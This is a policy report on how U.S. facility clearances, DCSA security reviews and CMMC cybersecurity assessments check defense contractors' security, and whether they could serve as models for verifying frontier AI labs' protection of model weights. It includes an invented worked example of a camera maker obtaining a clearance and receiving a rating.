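# Facility Clearances and CMMC Assessments as Models for Overseeing Frontier AI Labs' Security

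## Two American systems for checking contractors' security

The United States Department of Defense (DoD) buys weapons, parts, software and research from private companies, many of which cannot do the work without information that the government wants to keep from foreign intelligence services. DoD has two systems for checking that companies protect this information. In the older one, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a part of DoD, decides which companies may hold classified information and then inspects them. The newer one, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers sensitive but unclassified information. DoD set it up in 2020, revised it in 2024, and in July 2026 suspended the part that relied on outside assessors.

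The two systems matter beyond defense because frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also hold files that a foreign state might want to copy. Most of what outsiders know about the security of those files comes from what the labs choose to tell them.

### Three kinds of information

Both systems start from a sorting of information into three kinds.

Classified information is information that an official has designated, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, as needing protection for national security. It has three levels, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the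 President, the Vice President and officials designated in writing can make the initial decision to classify information. A contractor can carry an existing classification over into a new document, but it cannot decide that its own work is classified.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or a company on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. A typical example is an unclassified drawing of a military aircraft part.

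Federal contract information is the broadest and least sensitive kind. It is whatever the government provides, or a company generates, under a contract and does not intend for public release. The definition, as set out in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves out anything the government has already published and simple transactional data such as payment details. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

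The definitions of CUI and federal contract information depend on where the information came from, and hardly at all on how much harm its loss would do. CUI expressly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was made for one. So an AI model that a lab trains with its own money for its own commercial products is neither CUI nor federal contract information, no matter how dangerous its theft might be.

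### Which system covers which

Classified information falls under the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order created in 1993 to replace individual agencies' separate programs. The NISPOM is its rulebook, and contractors must protect classified information in a manner equivalent to its protection inside the executive branch. DCSA administers the program for DoD and 35 other agencies, covering an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

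For unclassified information, contract clauses set the security requirements. A government-wide clause lists 15 basic requirements for any company that holds federal contract information. A DoD clause requires contractors with CUI to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers areas including staff training, two-factor authentication and risk monitoring. GAO dates both sets of requirements to 2016.

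CMMC came later and, for most companies, adds checks on existing security requirements without adding new ones. DoD created it in response to a 2019 report by its inspector general, which found that contractors did not consistently implement the CUI requirements. Because the requirements are separate from the checks, DoD could suspend much of the checking in 2026 without lifting the requirements. The National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* confirms that both clauses remain in effect.

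The table shows the arrangement as DoD designed it, before the suspension. "Critical" CUI is the portion that DoD believes needs extra protection against the most capable attackers.

| Information | What the company must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | The NISPOM | DCSA, through recurring security reviews; the company also inspects itself every year |
| Critical CUI (CMMC Level 3) | 110 requirements, plus 24 enhanced ones | DoD's own assessors, every three years |
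| Defense-related CUI (Level 2) | 110 requirements | A private assessment organization, every three years |
| Other CUI (Level 2) | The same 110 requirements | The company itself, every three years |
| Federal contract information (Level 1) | 15 requirements | The company itself, every year |

The two systems overlap little. The NISPOM does not cover compliance with CUI rules, and DCSA may examine a cleared contractor's CUI during a security review only if a classified contract covers that CUI and DCSA has told the company which criteria it will apply. A company that builds a Secret radar and also keeps unclassified drawings of the radar's housing can therefore have to satisfy two sets of assessors, who apply different rules, for the same product.

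### The bargain

Nobody has to be a defense contractor. Both systems get their force from something the company wants and the government can withhold.

Under the NISPOM, a company must take part in security reviews to remain eligible for access to classified information. The government usually gives notice of a review but may arrive unannounced, and its inspectors may examine every area and receptacle under the contractor's control. If they find serious enough weaknesses, DCSA can invalidate or revoke the company's clearance, and the company then loses its classified work.

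Under CMMC, DoD's program managers decide which level a piece of work requires. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contracting officers will not award a contract, exercise an option or extend the work unless the company has a current passing result. The condition also applies to subcontractors that handle the protected information. It began to appear in contracts in November 2025.

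A company with access to classified information has to open up its whole organization. It must report changes in its ownership and any material change in foreign influence over it, run a program to detect insider threats, report adverse information about cleared employees, and arrange for investigators to interview staff in private on its premises. CMMC is much narrower, covering the computer systems that hold CUI, the systems that protect those, and anything else the company has not isolated from them. A manufacturer can put its CUI in one small walled-off network and have the assessors examine only that network.

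The first difficulty in applying this bargain to AI labs is that it binds a company only as far as the company wants government contracts. A lab that earns most of its money from commercial customers could turn the bargain down, or could accept it for a small government-facing part of the business and leave the systems that hold its most valuable models outside the boundary.

### How many companies

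In March 2026, GAO put the "defense industrial base", the private companies DoD relies on, at roughly 200,000 companies. About three-quarters of them are small businesses. Far fewer companies hold clearances. In April 2026, GAO cited a DCSA overview that counted more than 12,500 cleared facilities, with 5,500 classified computer systems among them. A facility is a site, such as a plant, laboratory or office, and one company may have several, so there are fewer cleared companies than cleared facilities. Even if each site were a separate company, the number of cleared companies would equal only about a sixteenth of the industrial base. Several thousand of the cleared sites hold no classified material, because their staff work with it at a government site or at another contractor's.

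The number of contractors largely explains why CMMC relies on self-assessment and private assessors. DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025. An agency of that size can at least attempt to visit 12,500 sites in rotation, but it could not visit 200,000 companies. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the CMMC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that part of its purpose is to give DoD a viable way to carry out the volume of assessments it needs.

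DoD handed the checking to somebody else mainly because it had so many contractors to assess. That reason does not apply to frontier labs, since there are only a handful of them, although each has thousands of staff and computing spread over many data centers, which makes it much harder to assess than a machine shop.

### Four kinds of evidence

Together, the two systems produce four kinds of evidence about a company's security. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because people use "cleared", "compliant" and "certified" as if they meant much the same thing.

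An eligibility decision is a judgement about whether the government should trust a company at all. The main example is the facility clearance, a formal determination that, from a security viewpoint, a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. A clearance shows outsiders that the government has looked into who owns and runs the company, but it shows much less about the company's security measures. Under the NISPOM, a favorable decision does not by itself authorize the company to store classified information.

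In a government inspection, officials examine how a company protects what it has. DCSA's security reviews are inspections in this sense, as are the CMMC Level 3 assessments by the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), DoD's own team of cybersecurity assessors. DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, some remotely, and each ends in a rating. The most thorough review that DIBCAC carries out under DoD's older scoring method begins with the contractor's own assessment and security plan. Government staff then go through the documents and have the company demonstrate that the controls in the plan exist. DoD already grades its confidence in such scores, and the rule's glossary, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and definitions*, assigns the score from this review a confidence level of "High".

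In a self-assessment, a company scores its own systems. Under CMMC, the company reports the result to a DoD database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, and one of its senior officials affirms every year that it still complies. Cleared companies also inspect themselves at least once a year. They write a formal report and keep it for DCSA to read at the next review, and the senior manager certifies in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has taken corrective action. A cleared company therefore knows that an inspector will eventually read its report, whereas a company that assesses itself under CMMC may never be inspected.

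The last kind is an assessment by a third party that the company pays. For CMMC Level 2, a private firm called a C3PAO (CMMC third-party assessment organization) examines the company's policies and records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a check on whether the company has implemented the controls, instead of taking its word. To keep the assessors honest, a private non-profit, The Cyber AB, authorizes and accredits them under a contract with DoD, and DIBCAC assesses their own systems.

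At Level 2, a self-assessment and a C3PAO's assessment cover the same 110 requirements. The CMMC rule also defines "assessment" the same way for both, as testing or evaluating controls to determine how far they are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. On paper, the two assessments differ only in who performs them, which makes CMMC an unusually clear case for studying how much the assessor's identity matters.

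### What a frontier lab has to protect

A frontier lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions or more) that training adjusts until the model works. Training is the expensive part, but anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training, and can also remove the safeguards the lab built in. The lab may not notice the copying, because the original weights stay in place, and it has no practical way to get a copy back.

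A lab also has to protect its training code, the software that turns data and computing power into weights, and its research methods, what its staff have learned about which approaches work and which fail. These are harder to isolate than the weights. Weights are large files in known places, although a lab that serves customers has to keep copies running on many machines, often in a cloud company's data centers. A research method may fit in a short message or in the memory of an employee who leaves for a competitor.

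The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But guidance alone doesn't help outsiders find out whether a lab has followed it.

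Public statements don't settle the matter either. A lab has good reason to keep them general, since details of its defenses would help an attacker. It also chooses which controls to mention, and without an agreed list like the 110 requirements, a reader cannot see what is missing. Even an accurate statement that a control exists doesn't show whether it works or covers every copy of the weights. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence, because a competent theft might go unseen. A lab's voluntary description of its security also offers less assurance than a contractual commitment, and even contracts did not ensure compliance among the contractors. The inspector general found in 2019 that they did not consistently follow the published standard their contracts required.

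Such statements would read much the same whether the lab's security was good or bad. Evidence gives an outsider *justified* confidence only if it would probably have been different had the security been poor. This test applies to each part of the two systems: the clearance decision, the inspection, the self-assessment and the paid assessment.

In both systems, the outsider who needs assurance is the government as customer. DoD keeps CMMC results in its own databases, and a C3PAO gives its findings to the company and to DoD. With a frontier lab, the outsider might be a federal agency that buys nothing from it, a rival lab deciding whether to slow down, or the public. Which parts of the contractor systems would give these outsiders good grounds to believe that a lab's weights are safe, rather than only a certificate?

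## How a company gets a facility clearance

A company gets its facility clearance before it sees any classified information, so the decision depends mostly on who owns the company and who runs it. In a 2022 briefing, DCSA staff explained that they grant the clearance based on the ownership, authority and control of the company's key managers and that, despite its name, it does not attach to a site or building. Jones quotes the briefing and collects many of DCSA's scattered figures in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide that the job board ClearedJobs.Net published in July 2026.

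### Sponsorship

A company needs a sponsor to get a clearance because it cannot apply for its own. The sponsor must be a government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance, according to the NISPOM rules in the government's online regulations (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). The sponsor can make the request at any stage at which the company would need classified information, including while the company is still competing for the work. A prime contractor must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if the subcontractors do all the classified work.

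DCSA rejects a sponsor's request if the sponsor cannot show that the company needs classified access. According to Jones, the 2022 briefing listed an unclear need for access as one of five common reasons for rejection. A contract that requires only background checks or entry to a military base does not qualify.

A company with no classified customer therefore cannot get a clearance, even if its security is excellent and it would welcome government scrutiny. A cleared company may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion, although it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. DCSA keeps the record of which companies are eligible, and prime contractors check that record before they give classified work to subcontractors.

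To be eligible, the company must also be organized under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, employ enough cleared people to run a security program, and be under no more foreign control than DCSA can accept. DCSA must also judge that the company poses no unacceptable risk to national security, which gives the agency wide discretion. Apart from a catch-all for other access requirements, none of the nine conditions covers the state of the company's networks or buildings.

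### The forms and the people

When DCSA accepts a sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. Counting from that email, the company must upload its governance documents and forms by Day 20 and submit investigation requests and fingerprints for its key managers by Day 45. According to an undated Department of Defense roadmap, DCSA staff hold a telephone survey between Days 5 and 10 to determine which documents the company's legal structure requires, and they review the package between Days 20 and 45. DCSA has no deadline for its own decision.

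The company signs DD Form 441, the DoD Security Agreement, and so agrees to follow the NISPOM. It also completes Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, which includes questions about foreign shareholders and foreign contracts. The company must explain any "yes" answer, and DCSA often sends packages back because the explanations of foreign contracts are vague.

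DCSA initially relies on the company's own account of its ownership, because the company fills in and certifies the SF 328 itself. DCSA can check the answers against the company's governance documents and a chart that traces ownership up to whoever controls the ultimate parent, and it can act on information from other sources. To stay hidden, an owner would have to falsify several documents consistently, which is possible but harder than giving a false answer on the form.

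Every cleared company must fill three posts. The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility, must stay fully informed about its classified work, and cannot delegate that accountability to a subordinate. This official appoints a facility security officer, who supervises the security measures, and an insider threat program senior official, who runs the program for spotting employees who might leak or steal information. One person may hold more than one post. Except in exceptional circumstances, all must be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.

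DCSA also looks for other people with real power over the company. Under the NISPOM's text in the eCFR, "key management personnel" include officials who hold a majority interest and those who can influence management or classified work, even indirectly. Jones reads this as covering a silent investor with a veto on the board. DCSA decides whether each of these people needs a clearance or can be excluded from classified access. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution using wording prescribed by the rule. It affirms that the person will have no classified access and holds no position that would let them harm the company's classified work.

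### Eligibility, storage and computers

An eligible company may store classified information on its premises only if DCSA separately approves its safeguarding capability and the government requires the company to store the material. To process classified information on its own computers, the company must also appoint a trained information system security manager, and a government official must assess and authorize the system.

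A consultancy whose staff read Secret documents only at the Pentagon needs no approval beyond eligibility, while a firm that designs a Secret radar on its own workstations needs all of these approvals.

### The test for foreign influence

The admission rules are most elaborate for foreign investors. The government says it intends to allow foreign investment where national security permits, and the procedures are meant to stop a foreign owner from using its position to get access to classified information.

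DCSA treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. This power can count even if nobody has used it yet, and it may come from shares, a contract, or influence over who sits on the board.

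A rule that DoD proposed in the Federal Register (2026) defines "foreign interest" broadly. The term includes foreign governments and their representatives, businesses organized under foreign law, and any person who is not a US citizen or national. A founder with a green card therefore counts as a foreign interest, even after living in the US for twenty years.

DCSA weighs the size of the foreign stake, the chain of parent companies behind it, whether a foreign government is among the owners, any record of espionage against American targets, the company's record of obeying US law, the sensitivity of the information, and the security agreements between the US and the foreign government. Because it considers all of these rather than applying a fixed percentage cutoff, a stake that is acceptable from one country may be disqualifying from another.

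Foreign debt and revenue can also create FOCI. If a company depends on a foreign lender or earns much of its income abroad, DCSA may want it to change the loan's terms, find other customers, or separate the division that does classified work from the rest of the company.

A company seeking its first clearance is ineligible until it has an acceptable remedy in place. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is in danger. It must notify DCSA when talks with a prospective foreign buyer begin. If the company cannot or will not agree on a remedy, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

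### Five remedies

The NISPOM lists five main remedies for foreign ownership, which the table puts in order of how much the investor gives up.

| Remedy | Investor's position | Investor's votes | Investor's directors | Company's access to classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | No board seat and no right to one | Unchanged | None | No added limit |
| Security control agreement | A right to board representation, without control | Unchanged | Keep their seats, without classified access | No added limit |
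| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Kept, but cannot yield a board majority | A minority, without classified access | Extra approval for the most sensitive categories |
| Proxy agreement | Ownership or control | Pass to US proxy holders | Proxy holders govern instead | No added limit |
| Voting trust | Ownership or control | Pass to US trustees, with legal title to the shares | Trustees govern instead | No added limit |

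A board resolution is little more than a formal promise. The board names the foreign shareholder, describes its shares, and certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not get it, and can be kept from it. Every year, the board certifies that the resolution still works. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director.

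A security control agreement requires at least one cleared US citizen to join the company's board as an outside director. This person must have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign investor. The board also sets up a permanent government security committee, made up of its outside directors and the cleared officers who sit on the board. The facility security officer works under this committee's authority, and management cannot replace that officer unless the committee's chairman agrees. The investor's director can still take part in board discussions of prices, hiring and strategy.

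The special security agreement is for companies that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls. The owner keeps a direct say in how the business is run but cannot hold a majority on the board. The company may lose work under this arrangement, because DCSA must generally determine that access is consistent with the national interest before the company can see "proscribed" information. This includes Top Secret material, intelligence sources, encryption material and nuclear weapons data. For some categories another agency must also agree, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear data.

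Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, cleared US citizens whom the government has approved take over the owner's votes, join the board and run the company independently. The owner may keep the right to approve a sale of the business or a large part of it, a mortgage of its assets, a merger, a dissolution or a bankruptcy filing, but is otherwise only a beneficiary. The legal difference is that a voting trust also transfers title to the shares, while a proxy agreement transfers only the right to vote them.

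A subsidiary can seek any classified work if its foreign parent gives up its say in how the company is run. If the parent keeps that say, customers with Top Secret work may avoid the subsidiary.

Every remedy stricter than a board resolution requires further plans, which DCSA must approve before it treats the arrangement as final. A technology control plan uses badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from its foreign parent's. DCSA meets the government security committee at least once a year, in addition to its ordinary inspections.

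The remedies address the risk that an investor will use its legal rights to obtain secrets or influence the company's decisions. They offer much less protection against a foreign intelligence service that owns no shares and breaks into the network or recruits an engineer.

### A worked example

Suppose Tamarack Sensors, an invented company in Colorado, makes infrared cameras. American founders and funds own 85 percent of it. The investment fund of a foreign state owns the other 15 percent and has a contractual right to name one of Tamarack's seven directors. The Navy wants Tamarack to compete for a contract classified Secret, so it sponsors the company for a facility clearance.

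Tamarack discloses the stake and the board seat on its SF 328. A foreign holding of 5 percent can be enough to call for a remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation*, so DCSA will look closely at 15 percent. Tamarack's ownership chart traces the fund up to the ministry that controls it. Naming an American to the board seat would not remove the problem, because a foreign government's representative is also a foreign interest.

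DCSA then works out how much power the fund has. One vote in seven does not give it control, but its state ownership weighs against Tamarack. The shareholders' agreement may matter more than the number of shares, because a right to veto the budget or the choice of chief executive could give a small investor a lot of influence. This example assumes that the agreement contains no vetoes and that the state is friendly and has a security agreement with the United States.

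The natural remedy is a security control agreement. A board resolution would not be enough because the fund has a right to a board seat, and a special security agreement would be excessive because the fund does not control the company. Tamarack adds an outside director to its board, forms a government security committee from that director and its cleared chief executive, and writes the plans that DCSA requires. The board passes a resolution that excludes the fund's director from classified information.

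The fund keeps its shares, votes and board seat. Its director still sees the commercial accounts and votes on the annual budget, but gets no papers from the committee and leaves the room when the board discusses the Navy's classified requirements. DCSA issues the clearance once the agreement is in place and the key managers have passed their investigations.

Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the fund gave up its seat, a board resolution might be enough. If it could veto the choice of chief executive, DCSA might conclude that it effectively controlled Tamarack, and the founders would have to negotiate the veto away or accept a special security agreement. If the fund belonged to a state that routinely spies on American companies, DCSA could refuse every remedy, and Tamarack would have to buy the fund out or give up the contract.

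### Citizenship

To access classified information, each employee must obtain a personal clearance in addition to the company's, have a need to know that particular information, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people the work requires, so it cannot have extra employees cleared for contracts it hopes to win.

Only US citizens can get personal clearances. Permanent residents do not qualify, and non-citizens awaiting naturalization cannot get even a temporary clearance. The NISPOM directs contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access, though contractors may employ any number of them on other work.

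The one exception is the limited access authorization. DCSA may grant it in rare cases, when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the agency that owns the contract must approve it. The authorization never covers Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data or encryption material, or anything the government has not cleared for release to the person's home country. It would help a company that needs one Norwegian sonar expert on a Secret project, but not much if a third of the company's research staff were foreign nationals.

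### How long it takes

DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables" for facility clearances, and Jones found no published average in any DCSA, GAO or budget document. DCSA's budget papers list 247 pending cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier years. DCSA issued 1,132 clearances that year.

These two numbers don't establish how long a case takes, and Jones warns against converting the queue into weeks. Dividing one by the other gives about 11 weeks, but that estimate would hold only if "pending" covered the whole process and the queue were stable. The count may leave out packages that DCSA has sent back for correction.

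In December 2025, DCSA reported that it handled roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returned 67 percent of them because something was missing or incomplete. The leading causes were faulty ownership charts, poor SF 328 answers, and lists of key managers that contradicted the company's governance documents. According to 2023 figures in JD Supra, DCSA rejected 70 percent of packages for new or upgraded clearances, and the average package went through 2.5 rounds. The two rates count different things, so the difference between them does not show an improvement. Both mostly measure paperwork problems and are little evidence of how often DCSA turns down a company because it is a security risk.

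The slowest step is often the investigation of the key managers. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's processing times for contractor personnel from October to December 2025 as 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. A company whose managers have never held clearances should probably plan on five months or more, even for Secret, unless DCSA grants an interim facility clearance, which it may do at its sole discretion.

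The trend is hard to read because the older numbers are unreliable. GAO found that much of the clearance data agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long the process took. Agencies said they had corrected their method starting in fiscal year 2025, and the government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* describes end-to-end times across the executive branch as still high but improving since then.

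Getting a facility clearance also depends on DCSA's funding. On October 31, 2025, during a lapse in federal funding, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025) announced that the agency would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting "excepted" activities, which continue during a shutdown.

### Ownership checks without a clearance

Until recently, a DoD contractor that handled only unclassified information did not have to go through any of this. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 extends FOCI checks to companies with DoD contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not the work is classified. DoD argues that foreign adversaries have used the lack of checks to buy into companies and gain access to their sensitive unclassified information and intellectual property.

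Implementation has been slow. The Department of Defense's internal policy, Instruction 5205.87 (2024), took effect in May 2024, but DoD did not propose the contract rule until May 7, 2026. Comments closed on July 6, and the rule was still a proposal when Butzel's *Analyzing DoD's Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026) appeared on July 21. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) anticipated a final version later in the year.

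Under the proposal, a bidder would send DCSA an SF 328 and contact details for its beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own it. DoD could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's database showed the company as eligible. If DoD found a risk that the company could mitigate, the company would have to agree to a remedy at the time of award and carry it out within 90 days. A section 847 contractor could therefore begin work before fixing the problem, whereas a clearance applicant has to fix it before getting access.

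Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior DoD official determined that a particular contract posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. DoD had not yet named that official when it published the proposal. Under this rule, a company that sold DoD an ordinary software subscription for $50 million might not have to disclose its owners, while a small manufacturer with a $6 million contract for custom parts would have to.

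DoD estimates in the Federal Register that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. The law firm Pillsbury estimates an expansion from about 2,000 companies a year to more than 40,000. Reviewing an SF 328 takes less work than a whole clearance case, but DCSA already returns two-thirds of a much smaller volume of packages for errors. PSC, a trade association for government contractors, warned of purchasing delays and asked DoD for clear DCSA review timelines. DoD's cost estimate covers the disclosures but not what companies would spend on the remedies.

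## How DCSA inspects cleared facilities

DCSA mainly uses security reviews to check how cleared companies protect classified information. DoD policy normally calls for a review every 12 months at facilities that store classified material or have a foreign-ownership remedy, and every 18 months at the rest. DCSA can move a review earlier or later depending on risk, but it postpones a great many because it has too few people to keep to the schedule.

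### A review from start to finish

An industrial security representative, DCSA's generalist inspector, conducts the review. According to GAO, one representative can finish in a day at a small facility that keeps nothing classified on site. A large site takes longer and may need information system security professionals, who examine the classified computers.

DCSA usually gives notice of an inspection, so the company has time to fix minor problems first. It can fill in missing training records in a week, but it would struggle to set up a working insider threat program in that time.

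The inspectors need to know what the company has that an adversary would want. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, they discuss the "approach vectors" that apply to the facility, the ways somebody might try to get its information, and determine whether the company has measures against them. Suppose Tamarack Sensors, the invented camera maker, has won its Secret Navy contract, stores Secret drawings and runs a small classified design network. Its approach vectors might include a stranger's detailed questions at a trade show or a request for data from its foreign state investor.

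Under an approach DCSA adopted in 2021, the inspectors also follow the classified work itself, going through the company's processes with its staff over the whole life of the product it is making under the contract. At Tamarack, they might start with the Navy's specification and ask who signed for it, which safe it went into, how an engineer's notes reached the design network, and what happened to the printouts. They can compare the answers with the written procedures and the records. They also check that Tamarack has fixed the problems found in the last review and advise it on how to improve.

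DCSA's field staff think it is very important to inspect facilities in person. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of them in spring 2025, and in eight groups participants called on-site reviews critical for finding breaches of the rules. One participant said that 90 percent of problems are found on visits. Another recalled that when inspectors returned to sites after the pandemic, they found many tasks undone, including software patches. These are impressions, and they may be biased because the staff also want more colleagues, but companies could have reported the unpatched software remotely and evidently had not.

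### Findings and ratings

DCSA calls a weakness a vulnerability if it breaks the NISPOM's rules and somebody could exploit it to reach classified information. Lesser lapses are recorded as administrative findings. DCSA ranks vulnerabilities roughly by how directly they endanger classified information, with "critical" above "serious", and sorts the serious ones into isolated and systemic. An employee leaving a safe open overnight once would be an isolated vulnerability, while having nobody at the company responsible for checking the safes would be a systemic one.

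A facility is in "general conformity" and gets at least a satisfactory rating if the review finds no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no "serious security issue". Inspectors decide between the top three ratings by adding up points, using a method set out in DCSA's *Introduction to the Security Rating Score* (2024). DCSA developed the method with an industry working group, tested it on data from 40 reviews, and introduced it on October 1, 2024. Under the previous method, described in a DCSA briefing (2021), a facility's overall rating was the lowest of its grades in four categories.

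DCSA still uses the four categories, with five criteria in each. A conforming facility starts at 100 points. It gains five points for each criterion it meets under "NISPOM effectiveness" and "management support", and one point for each under "security awareness" and "security community", for a maximum score of 160. DCSA does not deduct points for unmet criteria.

Serious isolated vulnerabilities can cap a facility's score at 130. The cap applies to a facility that stores nothing classified if it has any such vulnerabilities, to one that stores classified material if it has more than one, and to one that also runs classified computers if it has more than two.

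| Rating | Score | What DCSA does next |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 151–160 | Written follow-up within 15 days on vulnerabilities, 30 days on administrative findings |
| Commendable | 131–150 | The same |
| Satisfactory | 100–130, or 90 if the facility is not in general conformity | The same |
| Marginal | 70 | Formal compliance review within 120 days |
| Unsatisfactory | 50 | Formal compliance review within 30 days |

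Suppose the inspectors find two serious isolated vulnerabilities at Tamarack: the open safe, and a former employee's account that still works on the design network. Tamarack runs classified computers, so two are within its limit. It meets all five management criteria and four of the five on NISPOM effectiveness, failing the self-inspection criterion because its own inspection overlooked the account. With three awareness points and two community points, it scores 150, which is commendable and one point short of superior. A third serious isolated vulnerability would have cut the score to 130. If the inspectors found that Tamarack never closed the accounts of people who left, they could call the problem systemic. Tamarack would then lose general conformity, and DCSA would choose among satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory without counting points.

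The heavily weighted criteria mostly measure how well a company runs its security program. The five on NISPOM effectiveness cover prompt reporting and repair of problems, security staff who fully perform their duties, written procedures that the company follows, effective self-inspections, and continuous monitoring of threats and changes. None requires an attempted break-in, so a company could earn all 25 points and still be breached by a capable attacker using a method the rules do not cover.

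DCSA says that 99 percent of facilities are in general conformity, so at most about 1 percent can be marginal or unsatisfactory. Many cleared companies probably are careful, since their clearances are valuable to them. But in fiscal year 2025 DCSA completed reviews equal to only about 37 percent of the number of facilities, so the figure either relies partly on older reviews or leaves out facilities that inspectors have not visited recently. Because nearly every facility passes, a pass is weak evidence about any one company. The numerical score is more informative, but the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose classified contracts these companies perform, have only limited access to DCSA's compliance data.

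### What inspectors find, and what follows

At the end of September 2025, 1,032 vulnerabilities from completed reviews remained open. The largest group, 22 percent, concerned procedures, including those for insider threat programs. Training and briefings made up another 20 percent, decisions about who may see classified information 16 percent, reporting failures 13 percent, and information system security 11 percent. These figures exclude vulnerabilities that companies had already fixed, so they do not show how many problems inspectors found during the year. Of the open vulnerabilities, 78 percent had been open for 90 days or less, but 20 vulnerabilities had been open for more than 300 days.

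DCSA counts security violations separately. A violation means breaking the rules in a way that could reasonably result in the loss or compromise of classified information. DCSA recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Most were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. By September 2025, DCSA and the companies had closed 576 of them, after an average of 67 days.

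Contractors reported most of these violations themselves, so the total depends on how willing companies are to report them. A rise could mean either worse security or more honest reporting. The rating method gives companies some incentive to report, because one of the five-point criteria is for telling DCSA promptly about violations.

If a company can no longer protect classified information adequately, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified work while it tries to fix the problem. DCSA can then revoke the clearance if the company refuses or is unable to fix the problem, or has consistently shown that it cannot or will not protect classified information.

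This is a strong threat against a company that DoD can replace, but it is less convincing against the only manufacturer of a submarine part, because cutting that company off from new work would also hurt the Navy. The government would have the same difficulty with a frontier lab whose models it depended on.

### Duties between reviews

For its annual self-inspection, a cleared company can use the inspectors' scoring tool to calculate an unofficial rating. The quality of these self-inspections varies. Participants in six of GAO's focus groups said that when a self-inspection is inadequate, they usually find security problems, and several complained that some companies had "pencil whipped" it, filling in the form without doing the work. Even a bad self-inspection is useful to DCSA if an inspector later visits, because the inspector can compare the company's report with the actual conditions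 at the facility.

Insider threat programs have a similar weakness. Participants in six groups said that many companies do not implement them effectively, and one described companies that had the documents but no plan to carry them out. When an inspector asked about the program at a five-person company, the answer was that the staff look at each other "and that's it".

DCSA also continues to vet individual employees after they get their clearances, using automated checks of criminal, financial and other records that raise an alert when something changes. The checks may spot a problem quickly, but they protect little until someone has looked into it, and alerts that need an investigator have been piling up. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* puts DCSA's inventory of investigations at 98,000 in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, and attributes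 the growth to these alerts. The inventory covers government employees as well as contractors.

The company must also report security violations and employees' foreign travel to DCSA. It must report adverse information, which is anything that casts doubt on whether a cleared employee should keep access, and suspicious contacts, which are approaches that may be attempts to get classified information or compromise an employee. The NISPOM requires cleared defense contractors to tell DoD immediately about a cyber incident on a classified system, describe the technique the attacker used, and hand over a sample of any malicious software they have isolated.

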